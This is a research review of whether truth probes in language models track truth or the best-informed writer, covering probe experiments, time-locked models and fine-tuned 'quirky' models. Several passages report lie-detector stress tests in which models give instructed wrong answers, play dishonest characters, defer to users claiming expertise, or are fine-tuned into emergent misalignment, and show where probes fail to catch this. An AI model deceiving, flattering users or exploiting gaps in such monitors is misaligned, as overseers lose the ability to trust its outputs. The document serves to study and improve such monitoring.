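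Checked answers in one subject may also teach a model which sources to trust. Suppose that running programs shows that official manuals are right 95% of the time and forum posts 60%. In a pooled vote weighted by the log odds of being right, a manual would get log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and a forum post log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, about a seventh as much. A model might carry this over to history and give more weight to textbooks. Its history answers would improve, but so would its choice of the best-informed writer, and the truth variable and the best-informed-writer variable could still differ on a separating question. Better answers in an unchecked subject therefore don't by themselves show that a truth variable has carried over.

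The recent experiments bear on this indirectly, because they apply a probe trained on one subject to another without changing the model. The Canavan group trained a probe on comparisons such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", which can be labelled without relying on an authority, and applied it to other tasks. Earlier work was encouraging. Bao and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on simple statements also work on harder multiple-choice questions. But the probe trained on comparisons was no more reliable than the unsupervised methods on the mathematics problems with a distracting feature or on the political statements. In preliminary runs on the mathematics problems, adding more kinds of simple statement to its training seemed to make little difference.

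The probe's training labels were indisputable, so bad labels can't explain the failures. In comparisons of two numbers, the truth agrees with what a careful person would say and with several other things that happen to be right about numbers, so the probe may have learned any of them.

Wen and colleagues did change the model, though they used consistency where a developer might have used checked answers. They trained a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, on 5,000 comparisons that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled for itself. They then used the reward model to train an assistant, which scored higher on conversation and safety than an assistant trained on human labels, but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so even those for mathematics and coding were learned ratings rather than checks that the answers were correct.

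## Testing a trained model with probes

No training signal determines which of the two variables a model represents, so researchers have to look for them in a trained model's activations. The test has five steps. Researchers choose separating questions, fit a truth probe on easy statements, fit rival probes for other variables that could be mistaken for truth, apply all the probes to the separating questions, and then change the activations to find out which direction the model uses. Published studies have carried out most of these steps, though usually with a rival other than the best-informed writer.

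### The five steps

Researchers need the separating questions first so that they can keep them out of every later step. For each question, they record the true answer, the majority's answer and the best-informed writer's answer. For the lighthouse with the large library, these would be 34, 31 and 33 metres.

They then fit the truth probe on statements that nobody disputes and that the model almost certainly gets right, such as which country a city is in. The simplest probe takes the average activations of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

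θ = mean(activations of true statements) − mean(activations of false statements)

The result θ is the truth direction, and a statement scores high if its activations lie far along it.

Rival probes are trained in the same way on different labels. Researchers can train a likelihood probe on passages that end in a probable or an improbable word, and a majority-view probe on popular misconceptions, which most people would call true but which are false according to reference books. An expert-view probe is much harder to train separately, because its labels on settled statements would be the same as the truth probe's.

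One way around this is to use stories. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who wrote short stories in which a character's belief could differ from the facts. Linear probes recovered both the belief and the facts. If the character were a mistaken expert, the same method would give a direction for what an expert believes. Researchers would still have to check whether the model uses that direction for real experts outside the story.

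Researchers can also compare the same truth probe's output on two sentences. For a model trained on everything written up to 1955, these could be "Humans have 48 chromosomes" and "The leading cytologists believe that humans have 48 chromosomes". If the probe reads a truth variable, it can return different values, say 0.80 and 0.99, because the model may doubt the cytologists while knowing what they think. If it reads a best-source variable, it should return about the same value for both, because both values depend on what the cytologists believe. Researchers can run this test without knowing the right answers, but they need questions on which the model doubts the experts. The extra words in the second sentence can also change the probe's output by themselves.

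Fairly few separating questions can be enough. In the five-writer example, a truth variable would be right on 90% of them and a best-source variable on 10%. Suppose the probe reads its variable correctly 80% of the time. It would return the true answer on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions if it reads a truth variable, and on 26% if it reads a best-source variable. Each true answer multiplies the odds that the probe reads a truth variable by 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.85, and each false answer divides them by the same number. With 15 true answers out of 20, the odds rise by a factor of about 35,000. With 12 out of 20, they rise by a factor of 66. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so twenty questions about lighthouses that one surveyor mismeasured would count for much less.

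In the last step, the researchers add a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations,

a′ = a + αθ

and let the model continue its computation. If this makes the model call false statements true, the direction affects its answers. The researchers should do the same with every rival direction, and they should ask two kinds of question, such as how many chromosomes humans have and how many cytologists think humans have. In a model with both variables, the truth direction should mainly change the answer about humans, and the expert direction the answer about cytologists.

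| Truth probe on the separating questions | Effect of shifting along its direction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer where the experts are wrong | Changes answers to plain questions more than the rival directions do | Strong evidence for a truth variable that the model uses |
| Gives the true answer where the experts are wrong | None | The activations carry the answer, but the model may not use it |
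| Gives the experts' answer | Changes answers to plain questions | A best-source variable, or a truth variable with too little evidence to overrule the experts |
| Agrees with the likelihood or majority probe | Any | The easy statements were a poor guide to what the probe had learned |
| Stays near the middle | Any | The model has no view, or the probe mixes the two variables |

### True text and likely text

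Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark carried out much of this procedure in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), with likelihood as the main alternative to truth. They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. Their own datasets contain simple sentences about cities, Spanish words and pairs of numbers, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", as well as statements about cities joined with "and" or "or". To test the probes more widely, they added thousands of looser claims from earlier work, for example about companies.

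Negated sentences help distinguish truth from likelihood because a false one can be more likely than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for the ordinary city sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones. For Spanish words, it was 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that detected only likely text would therefore do well on ordinary sentences and worse than chance on negated ones.

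Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe directly on likelihood. They had a Llama model write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. This probe did well on ordinary Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets in which true sentences were improbable. Probes fitted on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the two larger models. These results are good evidence that the truth probe isn't a likelihood probe.

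Negated sentences also protect against subtler mistakes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false sentences about "larger than" separated in the opposite direction from those about "smaller than", while in the largest model both separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China. When two things are closely associated, sentences like "Beijing is in China" tend to be true and sentences like "Beijing is not in China" tend to be false. Probes generalised better when fitted on statements together with their opposites, so the procedure should include both.

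Before intervening, they had to find where the model stores the relevant information. They gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same text, but with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". The answer changed when they replaced activations at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the whole prompt. They took the activations at the end of the statement to represent its truth, and shifted those along each probe's direction.

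To measure the effect, let D be the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") in the model's answers, and D′ its value after the shift. For false statements,

effect = (D′ for false − D for false) / (D for true − D for false)

An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. If D were 0.60 for true statements and −0.60 for false ones, and the shift raised D for the false statements to 0.42, the effect would be 1.02/1.20 = 0.85. Marks and Tegmark measured an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, with a difference-of-means probe fitted on city sentences and their negations. The opposite shift, which makes true statements look false, had an effect of 0.97. Probes fitted by logistic regression classified the statements about as accurately, but their directions had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52,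 so probes with similar accuracy can find directions that affect the model's answers to different degrees.

In the same model, shifting along a rival direction, the difference-of-means direction for likely text, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though a probe along that direction was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood go together almost perfectly in the Spanish sentences they used for this test, but they list the result among their open questions. Researchers need to shift along every rival direction, because an effect of 0.70 for a truth direction would have looked convincing with no rivals to compare it with.

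### True answers and obedient answers

Later work has found other rivals. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a Party member from George Orwell's *1984* and a medieval physician. The models produced 8,916 answers, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant. The researchers then placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same description of the character, so that a probe couldn't use the description to tell them apart.

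They also built three tests in which the true answer has another property that might lower its probe score. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model predicts another one. In the persona-belief test, the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13". In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them. The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, give the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means that every false answer ranks above every true one.

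| Probe fitted on | Both answers in character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements in a chat, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

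The usual truth probes pass the likelihood test but fail badly on the compliance test, where they rank wrong answers that follow instructions above right answers that don't. Von Klinski and colleagues corrected this with the probe in the last row. They added training questions that came with an order to give the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was correct. Truth and obedience then conflicted in the training data, so the probe could no longer use obedience as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on three tests aren't surprising, because the training data prepared it for them. Its gain on the characters' answers is more impressive, because the training data included no such characters.

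The remaining rival explanations may be ones we haven't identified. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on the characters' answers, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score.

### Fifteen people with outdated beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, comes closest to including a mistaken but well-informed writer. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical roles. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. For each role, Anthropic's Claude wrote 120 statements in each of the main categories, half about the person's own field and half about general knowledge of the time.

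The main comparison is between false claims that people of the era believed, such as those about the aether, and false claims on similar topics that they already rejected. A probe that tracked truth would score both kinds alike, while one that tracked the speaker's beliefs would score the believed claims higher.

The experimenters tried four ways of inducing the roles. They described the character in the prompt, gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the person, or fine-tuned it on 300 answers in character. The fourth and most thorough method, open character training, used answers based on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, followed by the character's reflections on itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such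 as bad medical advice.

When asked about its name, birthplace and era, the model answered as the character every time with the descriptive prompt, 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning, and about half the time with the 32 facts.

The truth probe was built from 800 true and 800 false statements in the *Geometry of Truth* datasets. All four methods widened the gap between the probe's scores for the era's beliefs and for the claims the era rejected, by 0.46 for the facts, 0.56 for character training, 0.86 for the prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning. These figures are in the probe's raw units, which make them look larger than they are. After fine-tuning, the wider gap came mostly from lower scores for the rejected claims. Scores for the era's beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the calibrated scale, where false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

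Deeper training had larger effects. On the same scale, character training widened the gap by 0.20, and emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, these effects were 0.09 and 0.15. Character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the era would have rejected, and it made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often.

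The behavioural results are similar but harder to interpret. The experimenters had each model assert one of the era's beliefs and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama defended the belief 14% of the time, and the character-trained one 62%. Sturgeon and colleagues treat backing down as a sign that the model doesn't hold the belief. But the challenge mentions experts, so a model that only followed the best-informed writer might back down too.

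Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a rival probe to separate the falsehoods that people of an era believed from those they rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions here would typically differ from 0 by about 0.023.) The truth probe's average score was −1.10 for the falsehoods people of the era believed, −0.97 for those they rejected, and +0.41 for statements that both they and modern readers accept. So the activations contain information about what people of an era would have endorsed, and the truth probe mostly doesn't measure it.

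This distinguishes truth from the beliefs of a superseded writer such as Darwin, but not from those of today's best-informed writers, whose work the model has also read. The instructions for writing the statements define the era's mistaken beliefs as false "by modern scientific/historical consensus". To make the same comparison for today's best-informed writers, the experimenters would need 120 false claims that those writers believe, which they could not get by asking the writers.

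The change in probe scores after character training also doesn't show whether the model represents what is true or what the best-informed writer would say. The training may have changed the model's own estimate of what is true, or it may have made the model treat a Victorian naturalist as a better source than before. Either change would raise the scores of his mistakes and lower those of the discoveries he would have rejected.

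### General and specialised directions

A probe fitted on easy statements may not transfer to the separating questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) assembled statements that are true by definition, from observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted on one type generally worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, on answers in which the model deferred to a user or followed an instruction to play a dishonest person. A probe fitted on all the types of data together did well on all of them.

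Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of varying generality, some that work for every subject and some that work for only one. A probe fit on statements about cities might therefore do poorly on toxicology questions only because it found a truth direction that works just for geography. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on easy toxicology statements, and it should score well on those before they trust it on hard ones.

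The deference data are directly relevant to whether a model represents the best-informed writer. To create them, the researchers asked the model science questions, then repeated the questions with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as lying. But someone who changes an answer because a mathematician disagrees may have learned something. The switch is a lie only if the model's own estimate didn't change, so the probes' poor score on these answers could be due to wrong labels as much as to faults in the probes.

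The intervention step can also mislead. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along general and specialised directions while it considered 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions raised the log odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered them by 0.07. These changes are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. If general directions are only combinations of specialised ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest, a probe's truth direction could predict truth accurately in every subject and still fail the intervention step.

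They found a problem with comparing directions by cosine similarity, too. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, so two probes can look unrelated because of differences that never affect their outputs. Ying and colleagues instead weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the test activations vary:

similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

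Here u and v are the two directions. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The cosine of −0.003 between the truth and endorsement directions is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The truth probe's scores, which hardly differ between believed and rejected falsehoods, are better evidence.

### Statements without an answer, and statements in context

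The model may also represent no answer to a separating question. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a binary probe must still classify a statement that answers it as true or false. They tested sixteen models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added invented ones such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They call these invented statements neither true nor false for the model, since no text describes Staakess. The standard probes often classified them confidently as true or false.

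Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined the results. They also probed every word of a statement, because a sentence about a city's location becomes true or false at the country's name, and the model doesn't have to carry that information to the full stop. The combined probe did better than the binary ones, including on subjects it wasn't trained on. Its directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a low score for "true" isn't the same as a high score for "false".

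This matters for the test because separating questions tend to be obscure. If a binary probe returns the experts' answer on a question about an untested compound, the model may follow the experts, or it may know nothing about the compound and the probe may have guessed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a value of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read the activations. They calibrate their probe with a method that returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. But the guarantee holds only for statements similar to those used for calibration, and separating questions are deliberately unusual.

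How unfamiliar statements are labelled in the training set can also change the result. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe with invented statements labelled as not true, then refitted it with those statements labelled as true, without changing the model. Up to 40% of the probe's truth judgements flipped, with the most flips for word definitions. Relabelling familiar fiction, such as a statement that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, flipped at most 8.2%. Researchers should therefore decide how to label unfamiliar statements before they look at the separating questions, and probably report results for more than one choice.

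Context can also cause errors in a probe's output. Schouten and colleagues used pairs of statements, such as that four children are playing in some water and that the children are wet. Probes on the Llama 2 and OLMo models usually gave the second statement a higher value when the first supported it, as they should. But unrelated sentences and strings of random characters also affected the values, and the errors varied with the layer, the model and the data.

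The readings for the historical roles show the same sensitivity. On Llama, 32 neutral facts about subjects like Antarctica widened the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods by 0.33, compared with 0.88 for facts about the character. Sturgeon and colleagues took these readings at layer 30, where they found that a probe fitted on plain text did no better than chance on statements in a chat. Their main figures come from layer 56, where such a probe worked well. To limit these effects, researchers can use the same surrounding text for every statement and compare differences rather than single values. The comparison of "Humans have 48 chromosomes" with the sentence about cytologists would also need controls, such as "The leading cytologists have heard that humans have 48 chromosomes".

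Context offers one possible test, though. Schouten and colleagues found that moving the representation of an earlier statement along the truth direction could also move the representation of a later one. They also asked whether a model accepts an earlier statement as true or weighs it by its own estimate of whether it is true. A model that accepted every assertion would be following the writer of the current passage, but one that discounted assertions by its own estimate could still be using either a truth variable or a best-source variable. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that a model's beliefs are difficult to separate from common ones, and consider their results useful regardless of whose beliefs the apparent beliefs are.

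### Where the labels come from

The labels for all these probes come from well-informed writers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the locations of cities from GeoNames, a geographical database, the uses of medicines from DrugBank, and the meanings of words from an online dictionary. A probe that scored 100% on all three datasets would have matched these sources, but a probe for what the best-informed writer would say could do that too.

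Some experimenters remove the questions that could distinguish truth from what the best-informed writer would say. Von Klinski and colleagues discard every question where the ordinary assistant's answer differs from the accepted one, because they want to test whether probes detect what the model already knows. That is sensible for testing a lie detector, but it also removes any question on which the model had worked out that the accepted answer was wrong. One of the looser datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* includes only claims on which the human labellers agreed.

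Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a related problem, that a probe fitted to researchers' labels can capture the researchers' judgements instead of the model's. The labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Using easy statements reduces this risk, since the model's judgements probably match the labels, but it creates another risk.

A probe fitted on easy statements may combine the two variables. Suppose that the activations contain both, with t = 1 if the model takes a statement to be true and −1 if not, and s = 1 or −1 for the best-informed writer's belief. On easy statements, t and s are always equal, and the fitting procedure has no reason to prefer either. It might settle on equal weights, for example

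p = σ(3t + 3s)

For an easy true statement, p is σ(6) ≈ 0.998. For a statement on which the model's answer differs from the best-informed writer's, the two terms cancel and p is exactly 0.5. The probe would be nearly perfect in every ordinary test but useless on the separating questions, even though the model had a definite answer. If the best-source variable varied more strongly in the activations, the probe would weight it more heavily and return the best-informed writer's answer on those questions. Neither result would show that the model lacked a truth variable.

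Von Klinski and colleagues removed the compliance problem by training on examples in which truth and obedience conflicted. Similarly, researchers could fit the probe here on statements that the best-informed writer gets wrong. To label those statements, they would need answers that don't come from any writer the model could have read. Burns's test on questions nobody can answer needs no labels, but it can't show that the model's confident answers are right.

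### Labels that do not come from a writer

A researcher can measure the lighthouse herself with a tape, or test a compound that toxicologists have only guessed about. Neither the model nor its best-informed writer can have read the new result. But measurements are slow and often expensive, and most of them confirm what the experts thought. In the five-writer example, only 35 questions in 1,000 are separating, so a researcher who chose questions at random would need about 570 measurements to find 20 separating ones.

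A researcher can save work by measuring only where the truth probe disagrees with a specialist, provided that the probe is accurate. Suppose the model has a truth variable and the probe misreads 1% of questions. The probe would disagree with the specialist on about 44 questions in 1,000, and the measurements would support the probe on 32 of them, or 73%. A probe that misread 20% of questions would disagree with the specialist on about 221, mostly through its own errors, and would be right on 39, or 18%. If the model had only a best-source variable, this second probe would be right on about 10% of its disagreements. Telling 18% from 10% takes far more measurements than telling 73% from 10%, so improving the probe on easy statements first saves a lot of laboratory time.

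Proof provides labels that are easy to produce and nearly certain. A computer can generate any number of multiplications or check whether a program halts within a thousand steps. But these labels cover only mathematics and code. As with the multiplications earlier, they also can't rule out that the model predicts what a careful writer would conclude. The best test cases are conjectures that specialists expected to be true but that someone refuted after the model's training ended, and these are rare.

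Outcomes after the training cutoff cover many more subjects, including elections, prices and the results of clinical trials. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose statements from after a model's training period as natural examples of things it doesn't know. As with the December wheat price, researchers would have to wait for the outcome, and a single one proves little. If a pooled estimate gives an event a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 and the best forecaster gives it 0.5, an outcome favours the pool on average by

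0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08 nats

Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence, or about 56 independent questions of this kind. Events in the same month often share a cause, such as a recession, so researchers would need more questions than that.

Researchers would also have to know when the training data end. Developers often don't publish what a model has read, and later fine-tuning can add newer text. Once a model has read about an outcome, a measurement or a proof, that result no longer separates the two hypotheses, just as an error no longer does once the model has read the correction. Researchers who want labels that keep separating the hypotheses can keep their results private or train a model on texts they wrote themselves, with mistakes they chose.

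## Experiments on models whose writers are known to be wrong

Questions that separate truth from the best-informed writer are rare for an ordinary model, because its writers know nearly everything the researcher knows. A researcher can get more such questions by controlling the model's training text. She can train it only on text from before a discovery, fine-tune it to repeat a mistake, leave a fact unstated in every document, or write the whole corpus herself. She then knows answers the writers got wrong or never gave.

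### Models that stop reading in 1930 or 1913

Developers train a time-locked model only on text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, the US public-domain cutoff at the time. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

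Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. Poor transcription may explain some of the rest, since the whole corpus had to be transcribed from paper. In a controlled test, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. If talkie failed to weigh some old evidence correctly, garbled text could be the reason.

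*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

Fine-tuning a model for conversation can reintroduce modern beliefs. Levine and colleagues took their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias of the period, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues had a stricter rule, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "thou". A researcher looking for a truth variable can avoid the problem by probing the base model.

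### How later text gets in

Text from after the cutoff nearly always gets into the corpus, and people who build these models call this leakage. This is a serious problem for an experiment on old scientific errors, since one leaked textbook could contain the correction.

One way to look for leakage is to measure how much later events surprise the model:

bits per byte = loss on the description / (ln 2 × length of the description in bytes)

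Luo and colleagues measured language models' surprise at 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat over the centuries. Levine and colleagues did the same with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

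The other way to check for leaks is to ask the model about events. Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it knew of an event and when it happened, and counted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The best TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it (one of 1,168). The second figure is weak evidence that the training data is clean, because the model recalls so few events of any kind. If it recalled leaked events as rarely as legitimate ones, one success would suggest that its training data covered about 16 later events (1/0.062). The chat version of talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and none of the later ones, yet Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

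Some leaks probably come from misdated volumes. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, and Luo and colleagues identified a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* as a likely source. The series began in 1882, and the library catalogue gave its later volumes the date of the first. An early version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

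Both methods can miss small leaks. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on Chinese books from before 1840. A first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then rebuilt the corpus and searched it for later text, using signs that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four whole books were from 1840 or later, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

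The four later books had no visible effect on the model's surprise at later events. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, as one would hope for a model trained without later text. Liu also trained smaller models on different corpora, and adding later court records lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The measure can therefore detect a large body of later text, but it missed the four books. To test a model on one scientific claim, researchers have to search the corpus for the claim itself.

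### What these models have shown so far

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our...* reports a conversation in which Talkie answered questions about its future. It called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Plenty of well-informed people in 1930 would have written the same, so the answer fits both a best-source variable and a truth variable based on the evidence of 1930. A direct question like this reveals little about leakage, since the model gave this answer even though it had picked up some details of that war.

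Levine and colleagues also gave talkie a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new programs. It solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. No writer in its corpus had an opinion about Python for it to recall, but a competent person given the same examples would have made the same change.

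Neither group reports testing a scientific claim that the experts of the period denied. Luo and colleagues tested events and the meanings of words. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment on the motion of the Earth. De Bernardis trained a small model, with 110 million parameters, on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg after filtering out modern astronomy. He then fine-tuned it on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other authors from before Copernicus. He gave both versions 112 openings, such as "When Mars, Jupiter, or Saturn seem to reverse their course for a time", and had a larger model classify 1,680 continuations from each.

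Before fine-tuning, 4.2% of the continuations clearly asserted that the Earth moves and 3.3% favoured a stationary Earth. After fine-tuning, the figures were 3.3% and 1.9%. Most of the text was only partly coherent, and these rates are too low to say that the model leans towards either view. The model could also have picked up the idea that the Earth moves from the Gutenberg books, many of which were written long after Copernicus, or from Ptolemy himself, who describes the Earth's rotation in order to reject it. De Bernardis draws no strong conclusion, and he didn't use a truth probe.

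### A test with continental drift

Talkie would be a better subject for such a test, since it is larger and its training data includes scientific journals. A suitable claim is that Africa and South America were once joined and have since drifted apart. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed this in 1912, and an English translation of his book appeared in 1924. Most English-speaking geologists rejected the idea, largely because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent.

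The published evidence for continental drift was already fairly good. The coastlines on the two sides of the Atlantic fit together, their rock formations match, and fossils of a small reptile called *Mesosaurus* are found only in southern Africa and South America. Geologists explained the shared fossils by proposing land bridges that had since sunk. Most of them accepted drift only in the 1960s, after new measurements of the sea floor.

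Researchers would fit a truth probe on easy statements from before 1931, including geological ones, and apply it to the claim. Most writers and most leading geologists denied the claim, so a variable that tracks the majority view or the best source should give it a low value. A truth variable should give it a higher value than the geologists' opinion alone would justify, though not necessarily a high one, because the objection about forces was reasonable.

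But Wegener is a writer too, so a high value might mean that the model treats him as the best-informed writer on continents, or that it assigns high values to anyone who argues at length against the experts. To check the second possibility, researchers need dissenters who were wrong. Percival Lowell, an American astronomer, argued for years that intelligent beings had built canals on Mars, and most astronomers rejected the idea. If the probe's value rises as much for Lowell's canals as for Wegener's drift, the probe isn't responding to the evidence. Researchers could group J Harlen Bretz with Wegener. He argued in the 1920s that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State, and geologists rejected the idea for decades before accepting it.

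How many such comparisons would be enough? Suppose researchers match each dissenter who was right with one who was wrong and about equally well known. Suppose also that a truth variable would rank the right one higher in 65% of pairs, and a best-source variable in 50%. An average pair then provides

0.65 × log(0.65/0.5) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.5) ≈ 0.046 nats

of evidence for the truth variable if the model has one. Odds of 100 to 1 take 4.6 nats, so researchers would need about 100 pairs. History may not supply that many good ones, and someone who hasn't seen the probe's results should choose them.

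The modern twin is another control, because its training text presumably covers plate tectonics and a probe that works should therefore give continental drift a high value in that model. Old-fashioned wording could interfere, though. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, finds that models trained mostly on modern text can do worse than chance at filling in blanks in old passages, because they assign higher probability to modern-sounding answers. Researchers should therefore write each claim and its denial in the style of the period for both models.

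The most informative control would be to train one model without the passages on matching rocks and fossils, and another without the passages in which Wegener and his allies state their conclusion. If the value for drift falls in the model that lacks the evidence but not in the one that lacks the conclusions, the original model had been using the evidence. Retraining a model of talkie's size several times would be expensive. Liu trained a model with 983 million parameters in 21 hours on a single chip, so the experiment is affordable at that scale, though a model that small may not be able to weigh evidence.

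### Alice, Bob and their answers

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, and the researcher can decide exactly which mistakes the model will make. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight models separately on each of twelve sets of yes/no questions. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a false rule when it contained "Bob". Bob's rule for addition accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and under his rule for the Northern Hemisphere, a city qualifies if it lies east of Greenwich.

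They fitted linear probes only on Alice's questions, and mostly on the easiest quarter of them. Then they applied the probes to Bob's questions, where the model had learned to answer by his false rules. They measured the result with

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. The floor is the score of a probe that predicts Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one that predicts Alice's. On Bob's hardest questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, scored 0.79 there, recovering about three quarters of the gap. For transfer from Alice's questions to Bob's in general, it recovered 89% of the gap.

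The hemisphere questions are the most striking because they ask about the character's opinion. The prompt reads "Does Bob think that" a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and under Bob's rule the right answer depends on the city's longitude. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap towards the true hemisphere.

Probes on the middle layers found the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes found the answer the model was about to output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's.

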